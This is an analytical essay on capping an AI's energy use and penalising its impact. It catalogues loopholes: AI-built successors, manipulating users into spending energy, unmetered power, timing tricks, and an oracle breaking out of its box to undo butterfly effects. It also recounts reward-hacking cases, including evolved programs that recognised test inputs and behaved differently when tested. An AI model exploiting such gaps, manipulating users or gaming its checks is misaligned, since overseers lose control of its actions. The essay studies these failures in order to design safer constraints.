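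These are toy worlds, and Armstrong accepts that a real agent would face many more constraints. He adds that it would also have many more actions to choose from and would need only to lower its penalty, not remove it. Some measures held up in his analysis. One was a penalty on changes to a fixed list of facts about the world, which subagents did not get round because such a list does not refer to any particular agent. The equivalent for energy would be to measure all consumption in a region, whoever caused it.

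### Persuasion

People can use energy on an AI's behalf without any machine changing owners. Suppose the AI uses 0.24 Wh to write one message that convinces a company to build a 100-megawatt data centre, which would use 876 GWh a year. The rule permits this because the company pays for the electricity and decides how to use it.

This is the most natural loophole for an oracle, since it produces only answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that most oracles would have a motive to manipulate their users, and they think highly intelligent ones might be very good at it.

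The gap would close if the AI's budget included the energy people use because of its answers, but most advice would then exceed the budget. Suppose an engineer asks whether a bridge needs another 100 tonnes of steel, and the correct answer is yes. Making the steel takes roughly 550 MWh, about 5,500 times the budget. The AI could stay within its limit only by wrongly answering no or by not answering.

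A narrower fix would count only the energy that people use because the AI deceived or pressured them. It would treat the engineer and the data centre differently, as most people would want. But the hard part of applying that rule is telling manipulation from good advice, and anyone who can do that could forbid manipulation directly, without measuring energy.

### Power that the meter misses

Even the AI's own machine may use energy that bypasses the meter. Many servers have two power supplies, and a meter on one cable records only about half of the server's draw. An Ethernet cable can carry up to 90 watts along with its data, or nearly 790 kWh over a year. A solar panel or a battery could supply more.

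Dharna and colleagues describe an odder case from 2002. Two researchers, Bird and Layzell, used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to many candidate designs and keeps the ones that score best. They wanted it to wire transistors into an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steadily repeating signal, without the capacitors that normally set its frequency. One design scored almost perfectly without oscillating steadily. The tracks on its circuit board acted as an antenna, and the circuit amplified radio signals from nearby computers. It took mainly a signal from the room, and hardly any power. Bird and Layzell had assumed that the output would come from inside the circuit, but their scoring didn't check for that.

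A meter can also give wrong readings of what it does measure. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such failures from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. Near-perfect solutions appeared suspiciously fast. They applied forces so large that the number overflowed to zero, and the simulator recorded no strain on the aircraft. When users of GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, capped processor time, it produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time and never finished.

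Adding meters covers only the extra cables someone has thought of. The complete fix is to count everything that crosses a closed surface around the machine, but this brings back the problem of how to count the heat in the cooling water.

### Before and after the accounting period

A budget also needs a start and an end. An AI could charge a 500 kWh battery the day before a question arrives and then run on it with the meter at zero. The repair is to add any fall in stored energy to the metered inflow:

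C = E_in + (stored at start − stored at end)

By the energy balance, this equals the energy that leaves the machine. It accounts for the battery, but not for work the AI finished in advance. If the AI spends a month filling its memory with tables of results, the full memory contains practically no more energy than an empty one, so the formula leaves that work out. Counting the earlier work would mean dividing its energy among all the questions it might help answer, which is the same problem as dividing up the energy used in training.

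Lehman and colleagues describe how, in 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks and scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs, or for something that moved like a snake, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further. Their height gave them potential energy before the clock started, and the score didn't account for it. Sims fixed the test by letting each creature settle before he began measuring.

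The AI could just as easily delay its energy use until after the accounting period ends, for example by setting a timer that starts a large machine an hour later. Armstrong mentions the same difficulty for impact penalties, where an agent might put a vase on a conveyor belt that will smash it five turns later. Researchers have addressed this by comparing futures several turns ahead. A budget could likewise cover a plan's later effects, but those effects have no natural end date.

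If the limit applies to each question, the AI could also end its answer by inviting another question. Ten follow-up questions would bring the total allowance to 1,100 kWh. A lifetime limit would prevent that, but the AI would eventually be unable to answer even harmless questions unless someone renewed its allowance. It would then have a reason to persuade people to renew it.

Inspecting the machine only now and then creates a similar gap. Charles Ofria, another contributor to the collection, worked with small programs that copied themselves and mutated, and wanted to stop mutations from making them copy faster. His system measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying there. When he made those inputs look like the normal ones,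 the programs began sometimes skipping the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by luck. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates throughout the main run and removing any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

### Free energy in simulators

A simulator has its own written rules about energy, and errors in those rules can create energy from nothing. Sims found this when he went on to evolve swimmers. His simulator used the Euler method, which moves each body forward in small time steps as if its speed and the forces on it stayed constant during the step. A weight on a spring shows how this goes wrong. At every step, the method multiplies the weight's energy by

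1 + (ωh)²

where ω is the frequency of the vibration in radians per second and h is the length of the step. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a weight that vibrates once a second gains 0.4 percent per step, while one that vibrates ten times a second gains 39 percent. Sims's swimmers twitched small parts of their bodies very quickly and moved through the water at impossible speeds. His jumping creatures found a different error, in which knocking two of their own corners together threw them into the air.

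Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar experience with simulated soft robots made of cells. To run faster, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots shrank to a few cells, and the time steps became so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed them out with a corrective force. By repeating this, the robots vibrated across the floor using energy that had no physical source. The team increased the damping, set a minimum robot size and changed how it calculated the time steps.

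William Punch worked with physicists to search for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' well-tested formula for the energy of a group of atoms. The search placed all the atoms at the same point, which the formula rated as very low in energy. The physicists corrected the formula, but the next search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

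Later systems that learn by trial and error did the same kind of thing. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which simulated agents played hide-and-seek. The hiders first won by picking up a wall and running away behind it across an endless plain. The researchers enclosed the playing area and added a penalty for leaving it. The seekers later learned to stand on a box and surf it to the hiders' shelter, which worked because the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves without pushing against anything. The hiders learned to push ramps through the outer wall, where the seekers couldn't use them.

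No real machine can gain energy this way, so an AI could not copy these tricks outside a simulator. The cases are relevant because an energy budget, like a simulator, is a set of written rules about energy and can contain similar mistakes. They provide little evidence of how common such exploits are, because Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, and researchers rarely submit accounts of experiments that went as planned.

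The stories also partly support fixing rules as problems appear. After Sims fixed his simulator, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics, and GenProg's users eventually closed the loopholes it had found. But those researchers could watch the result, stop the run and try again.

The evidence from 2026 is thinner. Most of the cases that Dharna and colleagues published that year date from earlier years. *Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping* (2026) states in its introduction that learned control programs frequently exploit quirks in their simulators, but it is summarizing the field, not reporting a new measurement.

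### Searching the permitted plans

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats a formal definition from earlier work: a reward function is hackable if optimizing it can reduce the reward the designer really cares about. It adds that most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree. One of its examples is a drone that earns reward by hovering near the people it serves and dangerously drains its battery in the process.

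Under a budget, an AI looks for the highest-scoring plan that the rule permits. Suppose one permitted plan in a million exploits a gap in the rule, and these plans score higher than the rest. An AI that considers a thousand plans at random has a 0.1 percent chance of finding one, while an AI that considers ten million has a 99.995 percent chance. Because the AI picks the highest-scoring plan it finds, it will choose an exploit if it finds one. A more capable AI searches more thoroughly, so it is more likely to exploit a gap in the rule.

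An AI has reason to use these exploits only if they score higher than an honest plan. If the task is to look up a fact, and an honest plan already comes close to the maximum score, the AI has little to gain from a second machine or a persuaded user. Repairs help too, because a loophole is no longer attractive if using it lowers the score enough. But the AI needs only one loophole. If a designer closes five and each repair independently has a 90 percent chance of holding, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one is open. The repairs may not be independent, because a successor on an unmetered machine could do both the triggering and the persuading with its own electricity.

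Seeing no exploits in early trials is weak evidence that the gaps are gone. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict when reward hacking, or earning reward through a fault in the scoring, will take over during a model's training. It finds that the timing depends on how training proceeds, and that how often the model exploits the scoring at the start does not reliably predict it.

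## How much computation a fixed amount of energy allows

Suppose someone closed every loophole in the narrow budget, so that the AI runs on one sealed machine, has no successors, persuades nobody, and can use its 100 kWh only for computation. The cap then limits how many operations the machine can perform, and that limit depends on how much energy each operation takes.

The chip maker NVIDIA gives figures for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin chips, which reached full production in 2026. At its peak, the site performs 1.6 × 10²⁰ floating-point operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication, and these make up nearly all of a language model's computation. The site therefore performs 1.6 × 10¹² operations per joule, so 100 kWh allows 5.8 × 10²⁰ operations. With 4-bit numbers, which are less precise but good enough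 for many AI tasks, the same energy allows 5.0 × 10²¹.

AI clusters typically run at 45 to 55 percent of their hardware's peak computing rate, according to *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026). The paper uses 1.8 joules as a mid-range figure for producing one token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. At that rate, 100 kWh is enough to produce 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words. This is already a loose limit for answering one question, and the laws of physics would allow far more computation from the same energy.

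### Why erasing a bit costs energy

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release heat of at least

Q = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings. Jacobs, in *Deriving Landauer's erasure principle from statistical mechanics*, gets this result by counting states:

1. Erasing a bit means applying a process that leaves it at 0, whether it started at 0 or at 1.
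2. The basic laws of physics are reversible, so two different starting states of everything involved can't lead to the same final state. The bit ends at 0 either way, so the difference has to end up in the surroundings.
3. Suppose N microscopic arrangements of the surroundings fit their large-scale description at the start. Each can occur with a bit of 0 or a bit of 1, which makes 2N starting states. These must lead to 2N different final arrangements of the surroundings.
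4. All 2N must look the same on a large scale. Otherwise someone could measure the surroundings and work out what the bit had been, and the information would not be gone.
5. Entropy is k times the natural logarithm of the number of arrangements. It rises from k ln N to at least k ln 2N, an increase of k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain that much entropy by absorbing kT ln 2 of heat.

Jacobs lists four assumptions: this definition of erasure, the statistical definition of entropy, reversible physics, and a process that doesn't depend on the bit's value. Without the last assumption, a machine could check the bit and flip it only if it was 1, but it would then hold a record of the bit's value and have to erase that record instead.

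*Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) states the minimum heat released by erasing a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If 90 percent of a memory's bits are 0, a machine can compress the contents before erasing them, which lowers the minimum per original bit by about half. The same paper gives the actual heat as the minimum plus the temperature T times the entropy produced during erasure. Only an arbitrarily slow process produces no entropy, so real erasure always releases more heat than the minimum.

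### The gap between chips and the limit

At 300 K, about room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 100 kWh is enough for at most 1.25 × 10²⁹ erasures. A machine in deep space at 3 K could do a hundred times as many with the same energy. Refrigerating a machine to 3 K on Earth wouldn't give the same gain, because pumping its heat back up to 300 K takes at least as much work as the lower temperature saves.

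If each FLOP were one erasure, the Rubin site would fall short of the limit by a factor of about 200 million with 16-bit numbers and 25 million with 4-bit numbers. The actual gap is smaller because a FLOP involves many erasures. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that even a well-optimized CMOS chip, the usual design, must switch 30 to 3,000 transistors for one 4-bit operation. If each switch erases one bit, the gap for 4-bit numbers shrinks to a factor of between about 10,000 and 1 million. Because a FLOP is not a single erasure, Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, lists chips and the Landauer limit side by side but warns that the comparison is only qualitative.

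Ho and colleagues also estimate how efficient ordinary chips could become. Efficiency is limited because a transistor needs ten to a hundred times the Landauer energy to hold a bit reliably, the chip must charge the wires between transistors, and some current constantly leaks. Their central estimate of the ceiling is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, which they put at about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. This is about 340 times the figure for the Rubin site, where some of the energy runs equipment other than the AI chips. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, converts the ceiling to about 3 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule.

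| Hardware or limit | Operations per joule | Operations on 100 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin site, 16-bit | 1.6 × 10¹² | 5.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Rubin site, 4-bit | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 5.0 × 10²¹ |
| Ceiling for ordinary chips, 4-bit | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Landauer limit, 3,000 erasures per operation | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 4.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Landauer limit, 30 erasures per operation | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 4.2 × 10²⁷ |
| Landauer limit, single erasures | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.25 × 10²⁹ |

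Litowitz and colleagues calculate a far larger gap, a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁹. They compare the 1.8 joules used for a token with the minimum energy needed to erase only the roughly 12 bits of information they assign to it, although current hardware performs about 10¹² operations to produce those bits. Their minimum would apply only to a machine that could do all the intermediate computation without erasing anything.

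### Computing without erasing

Such a machine is possible in principle because Landauer's argument sets a minimum energy for erasing information but not for computing. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, so the gate has lost information. The Toffoli gate has three inputs and three outputs. It leaves the first two bits unchanged and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again restores the original bits. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023) credits Landauer himself with embedding the AND gate in this way.

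Charles Bennett showed how a whole program could work like this. The machine computes the answer while keeping every intermediate result, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the computation backwards, which returns everything except the copy to its starting state. *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation* concludes that a reversible computation of any size could, in principle, run on a single unit of energy. A cap of 100 kWh would therefore not limit how much an ideal machine of this kind could compute.

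Storing the intermediate results is one practical obstacle. Keeping one bit for each of the 5.0 × 10²¹ operations in the running example would take about 630 million terabytes. A program can store less by recomputing some results when it needs them, but this takes longer. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) cites general methods for making any computation reversible, but these increase either memory use quadratically or running time exponentially.

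Speed is another. *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* (2022) derives a lower bound on the entropy each reversible operation produces, which is proportional to how fast the machine runs. Let the energy lost per operation be cr, where r is the number of operations per second that each processor performs and c is a constant. If M processors run for a time t, they perform n = Mrt operations and lose a total energy of E = ncr. Eliminating r gives

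n = √(EMt/c)

With the same energy, a reversible computer can do twice as many operations if it has four times as long or four times as many processors. An energy cap would therefore limit it only if its time and hardware were also limited.

Correcting errors reintroduces some erasure, because the machine has to get rid of the information about what went wrong. If one operation in a million fails and each correction erases 100 bits, the machine erases one bit per 10,000 operations on average. The limit for 100 kWh is then about 10³³ operations, which is finite but too high to be a useful restriction.

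Engineers are a long way from building such a computer. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) notes that quantum circuits, which can approximate reversible logic, need heavy error correction and waste energy overall. It adds that conventional chips lose 30 to 60 percent of their energy in wires and signal repeaters, and that reversible logic gates would not change this. *Gigahertz Sub-Landauer Momentum Computing* (2022) models a superconducting device that swaps the two values of a bit using 0.43 of the Landauer energy, but a working processor would need much more than this one modeled operation.

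### Entropy production as a bound on search

Stephen Fowler suggested using the limit for safety in a short LessWrong post, *Entropy production partially solves the Strawberry Problem*. His main proposal concerns an AI's effects on the world, but he added a second application. Monitoring the entropy that an agent produces while it searches for a plan would put an upper bound on the number of steps in the search, and so on how strongly it optimizes. The bound seemed to him not to depend on the technology that carries out the search. If each step erases at least b bits and the machine produces entropy Σ, the number of steps is at most

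n = Σ / (bk ln 2)

For an ordinary computer, this is an energy cap in different units, because nearly all the entropy comes from heat and equals the electricity used divided by the temperature. A 10-kilowatt server at 300 K produces 33 joules per kelvin of entropy each second, enough for 3.5 × 10²⁴ erasures. At the Rubin site's efficiency, it performs 1.6 × 10¹⁶ 16-bit operations in that second. Fowler concedes that his bound is many orders of magnitude above the efficiency of today's computers, so it would not restrict any search they could run.

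I also doubt that the bound holds for every technology, because it assumes that each step erases something, which isn't true of a reversible search. Suppose a machine scores a billion plans in random order and keeps the best so far. It can reverse the work of scoring each plan, and it needs to store or erase the previous best only when a better plan replaces it, which happens about 21 times on average. If a plan takes up 1,000 bits, the search has to store or erase about 21,000 bits, rather than billions.

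The number of steps is also a poor measure of how strongly a search optimizes. Suppose a plan consists of yes-or-no choices, and the only method is to try every combination. If each try erases one bit, 100 kWh at the Landauer limit covers 96 choices. The Rubin site, at one 4-bit operation per try, could cover 72 with the same energy. The Landauer limit allows about seven orders of magnitude more tries, but this adds only 24 choices. If the machine can test each choice separately, however, it needs only 96 tests to settle all 96. A better method can therefore make far more difference than any realistic change in the energy budget.

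### Does a dangerous plan need a minimum of work?

A more general idea is that thinking is work in the physical sense, and that a dangerous plan needs some minimum amount of it. This "cognitive work" is a directed change in information that would be unlikely to happen by chance. For example, narrowing four equally likely possibilities to two takes one bit of cognitive work. If catastrophic plans needed much more cognitive work than useful ones, a designer could set the budget between the two amounts. Fowler similarly conjectures that economically useful tasks need much less entropy than an existential disaster would.

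This is partly correct. Setting a memory from an unknown state to a particular one reduces its entropy, which requires at least kT ln 2 of work per bit. But the minimum for writing a 10,000-bit plan over random data is only 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, and the budget of 100 kWh is about 10²⁵ times as large. The minimum also depends on the number of bits, not their content, so it is the same for a bread recipe and a nerve gas recipe of equal length.

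The claim that danger increases with energy use is unproved. A useful minimum for the energy needed to find a dangerous plan would have to be based on how hard such plans are to find, which thermodynamics doesn't determine. That minimum might be low for some plans. Designing a safe drug may take more computation than designing a poison, because the drug has to meet more requirements. Some of the work may also have been done before the AI received the question, during training or in someone else's laboratory, and copying a finished plan takes almost no energy.

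Human brains are evidence that any minimum can't be very high. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so 100 kWh would power one for 208 days. People have planned wars and designed weapons using about that much energy, though they also relied on what others had learned. Sharma assumes that a brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second, give or take a factor of ten, and that AI hardware sustains about 10¹² operations per joule in practice. On those figures, 100 kWh runs about ten hours of brain-equivalent computing now and would run 208 days of it if machines became as efficient as brains. Sharma intends this as a rough comparison and doesn't claim that this much computing reproduces a mind.

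### The same cap on better machines

According to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), computers of the 1940s used about 100 joules per operation. At that rate, 100 kWh would have allowed 3.6 million operations, which a modern phone can do in well under a second. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading AI chips had been doubling every two years. If that rate had held since January 2012, when the 100 kWh proposal appeared, the same energy would now allow more than a hundred times as many operations as it did then.

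Energy efficiency may be improving more slowly for numbers of a given length. Epoch AI puts the H100, a chip from 2022, at 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. Its 2025 successor, Blackwell Ultra, performs 2.5 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second according to Epoch AI's *peak performance hardware on different precisions*, and draws up to 1,400 watts according to NVIDIA. That is 1.8 × 10¹² operations per joule, an improvement of only about 8 percent a year. Much of the recent gain comes from using shorter numbers. Blackwell Ultra performs 1.1 × 10¹³ operations per joule with 4-bit numbers, but designers can't shorten numbers much further.

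Better software also lets a fixed amount of energy achieve more, because it reduces the computing needed for a given level of performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates in which that requirement halves every six to eight months. The estimates measure different things, from the computing used in training to the price of using a model, so their agreement may be partly a coincidence. Prices also don't reliably track energy use. Litowitz and colleagues report that the price of reaching a fixed test score fell by a factor of 1,000 between late 2021 and late 2024, but two of the six causes they list, including competition between companies, lowered the price without saving any energy.

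A designer who set a budget of 100 kWh and wanted it to keep allowing the same amount of thought would therefore have to lower it whenever chips or programs became more efficient. An AI that can rewrite its own software makes this harder, because it could use part of its budget to find a more efficient way to think and then do more thinking with the rest.

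## Charging the AI for everything its actions influence

An AI that computes very little can still give an answer that starts a fire or sets other machines running. Instead of closing such gaps in the accounting one at a time, a designer could count every energy flow that the AI's actions alter against its energy budget. The total would then include the energy released by fires it starts and the energy used by its successors and the users it persuades, along with almost every other energy flow on Earth.

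### Why the charge stops guiding choice

The argument against so wide a rule has four steps.

1. Every act slightly changes everything in its future light cone. Moving a finger or switching a transistor shifts some mass, and the change in its gravity spreads outwards at the speed of light.
2. Many systems, including the weather, are chaotic. Small differences in them grow until they are as large as the system allows.
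3. Whatever the AI does, it therefore alters the course of nearly the same enormous amount of energy, and every act gets nearly the same charge.
4. Subtracting the same amount from every option doesn't change which option scores highest.

This failure is called saturation. In the penalty formula U = u − μR, if R is at its maximum for both plan a and plan b, then U(a) − U(b) = u(a) − u(b) for any μ, so the AI chooses between them as if it had no penalty.

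The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, which drives the weather. If the rule charges the AI for one hour of this energy because the AI has changed which air the sunlight warms, the total is about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ kWh, more than a trillion times the budget of 100 kWh.

However, step 4 does not follow from the charges being nearly the same. A penalized AI chooses between plans based on the difference in their charges, so any amount common to every plan cancels out, and a small difference can still matter. Suppose the rule adds up all the sunlight the Earth absorbs between the AI's act and the end of the year. By waiting one second, the AI lowers its charge by about 33 billion kWh, more than 350 times the energy of the fuel-depot fire. The penalty would then affect when the AI acts far more than whether it burns down the depot. So a wide charge may still influence the AI, but through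 differences that have little to do with harm.

Saturation might also appear only after the AI has become too capable for anyone to switch off. An AI in training may have a simple model of the world in which each act affects only a few things, so the penalty seems to work. Once it learns enough physics to conclude that each act affects everything, the penalty becomes the same for every option.

### Thirty collisions

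The French mathematician Émile Borel illustrated the second step in 1914. He argued that moving a gram of matter by a centimetre, very far from Earth, would alter gravity here enough to send gas molecules along completely different paths within a second. The physicist Michael Berry later published a similar calculation. *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy* (Palmer, 2023) repeats Berry's calculation for a butterfly in the Andromeda galaxy.

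Palmer treats air molecules as hard balls of radius R that travel an average distance l between collisions. If a ball's direction is slightly off, it strikes the next ball at a slightly different point, and the curved surface magnifies the error. After M collisions, an initial error of Δθ₁ has grown to

Δθ_M ≈ (l/R)ᴹ × Δθ₁

In air, a molecule travels about 10⁻⁷ metres between collisions and has a radius of about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, so each collision multiplies an error in its direction by about 1,000. If a wing weighing 10⁻⁵ kilograms moves one centimetre at a distance of 10²² metres, it changes the molecule's direction by about 10⁻⁹⁰ radians. Since 1,000³⁰ is 10⁹⁰, the direction is completely uncertain after about 30 collisions. The effect takes over two million years to arrive, but the 30 collisions then take only about 30 billionths of a second. A single electron at the edge of the visible universe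 would make the direction just as uncertain after about 50 collisions.

This leaves out the fact that gravity doesn't affect whether two molecules collide if it pulls them equally. Only the difference between the two pulls matters, and for molecules 10⁻⁷ metres apart, that difference is smaller than the pull itself by a factor of about 10²⁹. Correcting for this adds only about ten collisions, so moving a gram by a centimetre still scrambles the air 1,000 kilometres away after about 18 collisions. Almost anything a person does after reading an AI's answer involves a larger movement than that.

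Gravity isn't necessary. Palmer (2025) estimates in *A Deterministic Model of Free Will* that a billiard ball's direction becomes completely uncertain after about 16 collisions if its starting position is uncertain by only 10⁻³⁵ metres.

These calculations describe the paths of individual balls or molecules. The air's temperature and pressure depend on averages, so they stay the same even when every molecule takes a different path. The saturation argument also requires larger differences to grow. According to Palmer, disturbed molecules take a couple of weeks to change a large-scale weather pattern, such as one that produces a tornado. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes how lifting a finger could change the weather, which could delay a conception by seconds, so that a child with different genes is born. But two weeks of altered weather don't move the coal in a mine, so step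 3 exaggerates how much an act changes in the short run.

### A total that never changes

Conservation of energy creates a separate problem. At any time t after the AI acts, the act's future light cone covers a sphere, and everything outside that sphere is the same whatever the AI did. If total energy is conserved, the total inside and outside together is also the same. Subtracting the outside gives

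E_inside(t, after starting the fire) = E_inside(t, after looking up a fact)

A rule that charges the AI for the total energy in the affected region charges every plan the same enormous amount. A rule that charges for the difference from a baseline charges every plan nothing. Both results assume that total energy can be defined, which is difficult in an expanding universe.

The designer could instead divide the region into small cells and add up the size of the difference in each:

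R = Σ |E_i(with the act) − E_i(baseline)|

Moving energy from one place to another now counts. The AI is therefore charged for the fire, because the petrol's energy leaves the tank, but it is also charged for changes in the weather. The world's winds together have roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ kWh of kinetic energy. Once the weather has diverged from the baseline, the winds differ in almost every cell, so the sum is about that large even if the AI only looked up a fact. The fire's 91 GWh would add about half a millionth to that sum.

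### Counting only what the AI can predict

The main reply to the saturation argument is that an AI should answer only for differences it can predict. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because the voter has apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The breakfast had a large effect, but they argue that it shouldn't count as high impact, since many other minor events could have changed the result.

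To apply this idea, the AI has to calculate the expected energy with and without its action, then subtract. Suppose it estimates a 10 percent chance that a hurricane will strike Florida on a certain day next year, whether or not it answers a question, and chaos makes the two outcomes independent. The chance that the hurricane strikes in only one case is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 percent. A hurricane's winds dissipate about 36 billion kWh in a day, so the expected size of the difference is about 6.5 billion kWh. But the expected energy is 3.6 billion kWh in both cases, so the difference between the expectations is zero. Armstrong specified comparing the expectations in an early version of the proposal, because an AI that estimates how different the two worlds will turn out to be always gets a large number.

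A rule based on predictions can catch an AI that releases poison without knowing whom it will hurt, if the variables it tracks include the total number of poisoning deaths. Suppose the poison will kill 100 people at random in a city of a million. Each resident's chance of dying rises by only 0.01 percentage points, so tracking each resident separately would show almost no effect. But the probability of at least 50 poisoning deaths jumps from nearly zero to nearly one.

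### The coarse-graining formula

Armstrong and Levinstein turn the idea into a formula. X is the event that the AI's start signal arrives, ¬X is the event that it doesn't, and V is one possible set of values for all the variables on the designers' list. Coarse-graining treats any two worlds with the same V as the same. The penalty is

R = max |P(V|X) − P(V|¬X)|

where P is the AI's own estimate of probability and the maximum is over every possible V. Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI only has to predict them.

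Consider two variables, a county's electricity use and the air pressure in Dhaka, and two plans. The AI could look up a fact in a library, or it could start copies of itself on machines all over the county.

| Electricity use and pressure | Without the AI | Library plan | Copying plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use, low pressure | 45% | 44.95% | 5% |
| Normal use, high pressure | 45% | 44.95% | 5% |
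| High use, low pressure | 5% | 5.05% | 45% |
| High use, high pressure | 5% | 5.05% | 45% |
| Largest difference, R | | 0.0005 | 0.40 |

If μ is 10, the library plan loses 0.005 points and the copying plan loses 4. Since the task score u can't exceed 1, the AI chooses the library plan. It doesn't matter whose electricity the copies use, as long as they run in the county.

Real lists would be much longer. Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of variables, so that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of them. But adding variables can shrink the penalty to almost nothing. Suppose the designers add 30 yes-or-no facts about the weather, each equally likely to be true or false and unaffected by the AI. Each row of the table splits into about a billion rows, every probability shrinks by the same factor, and R for the copying plan falls from 0.40 to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

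Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of the maximum. One option is to add up the differences over all the rows and halve the result. The copying plan then gets 0.8 however many unaffected variables the designers add. But if a harmless plan shifts each of a billion independent, evenly balanced variables from 50 to 50.1 percent, the halved sum is almost exactly 1, its maximum, and the penalty saturates again. Comparing the variables one at a time avoids both problems, but it would miss a plan that changes many things slightly in a coordinated way.

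### A sneeze and a hurricane

In 2012, Armstrong asked LessWrong readers for help with the mathematics of reduced impact. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that coarse-grained measures lead the AI to use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its butterfly effects and force the world back towards its baseline. In his example, someone asks an oracle whether a program halts. The oracle answers yes, and seeing the answer makes the person sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle realises this, breaks out of its box, and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

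The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought that chaos made this less likely, because the penalty depends on what the AI believes. If a chaotic system has many random inputs, changing one of them barely changes the probabilities of the outcomes. He suggested thinking of the hurricane as something that happens if an odd number of a million small events happen. Changing any one event always reverses the outcome, but the AI can't tell in which direction unless it knows all the others. If it can predict each of n other independent events with probability q, then changing one event shifts its probability of a hurricane by

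(2q − 1)ⁿ

When q is 99.9 percent, the shift is 82 percentage points with 100 other events, about two in a billion with 10,000, and about 10⁻⁸⁶⁹ with a million.

The commenter wedrifid objected that physics still produces a hurricane in one case and not in the other, and that the "background probability" reflects only someone's ignorance. Christiano answered that many of the inputs are quantum events, which no predictor could know in advance. Later work on gases supports him. *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (2012) calculates how quickly collisions amplify the quantum uncertainty in a ball's position until it is unclear which ball it will hit next, and concludes that this uncertainty alone would account for all the fluctuations in a gas of such balls. *Indeterminism and classical mechanics* (2026) estimates that the path of a single gas molecule loses its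 physical meaning after about 10⁻⁸ seconds, before the butterfly in Andromeda could scramble it.

wedrifid then offered an example without any weather. Suppose the program halts, and knowing this proves a theorem. The proof leads to new physics, the physics leads to a new way of producing energy, and the AI can predict that each likely result differs greatly from its baseline. Refusing to answer might reveal even more. Yudkowsky agreed that one predictable side effect was enough for his argument. His own version was an answer that causes a researcher to break up with a partner, after which the oracle goes to any lengths to reunite them.

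Christiano narrowed his claim to a sealed box with a penalty covering only the next hour, and said he was defending this setup only against the objection about butterfly effects. Yudkowsky asked whether the time limit and restricted output made it safe, with the impact measure adding nothing. Christiano doubted that a minimal-impact AI could do useful tasks.

Christiano has the better argument about chaos, because an AI has no reason to control a hurricane if it can't tell whether its answer made one more or less likely. Yudkowsky's objection still applies to effects that the AI can predict but can't avoid. However, covering the world in nanotechnology is itself an enormous departure from the baseline, so the objection must also assume that the list of variables doesn't include this change or that averaging makes its contribution to the penalty negligible.

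Armstrong tried to prevent the averaging by basing the penalty on the largest deviation at any moment. An AI that seized the world and later put everything back would still be penalized for the seizure. He added that an AI able to trace the butterfly effects would see that any answer causes a large deviation, and would therefore output nothing. That is safe if outputting nothing has no penalty, but the AI becomes useless when it gets good at prediction. Another commenter pointed out that if the AI is useful at all, the world will look very different in 10⁸ years. That difference could be the maximum, in which case smaller deviations before then would add nothing to the penalty.

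### Choosing the world to compare with

All these penalties depend on the baseline. Naiff and Goel discuss three baselines, each of which gives the AI some bad incentives. If the baseline is the world as it was when the AI started, the AI has a reason to stop anyone else from changing it. If the baseline is a world in which the AI never acted, the AI has a reason to reverse its own past effects, even if people now depend on them. If the baseline is a world in which the AI stops acting now, a self-driving car entering a bend compares its choices with the crash that would happen if it stopped steering.

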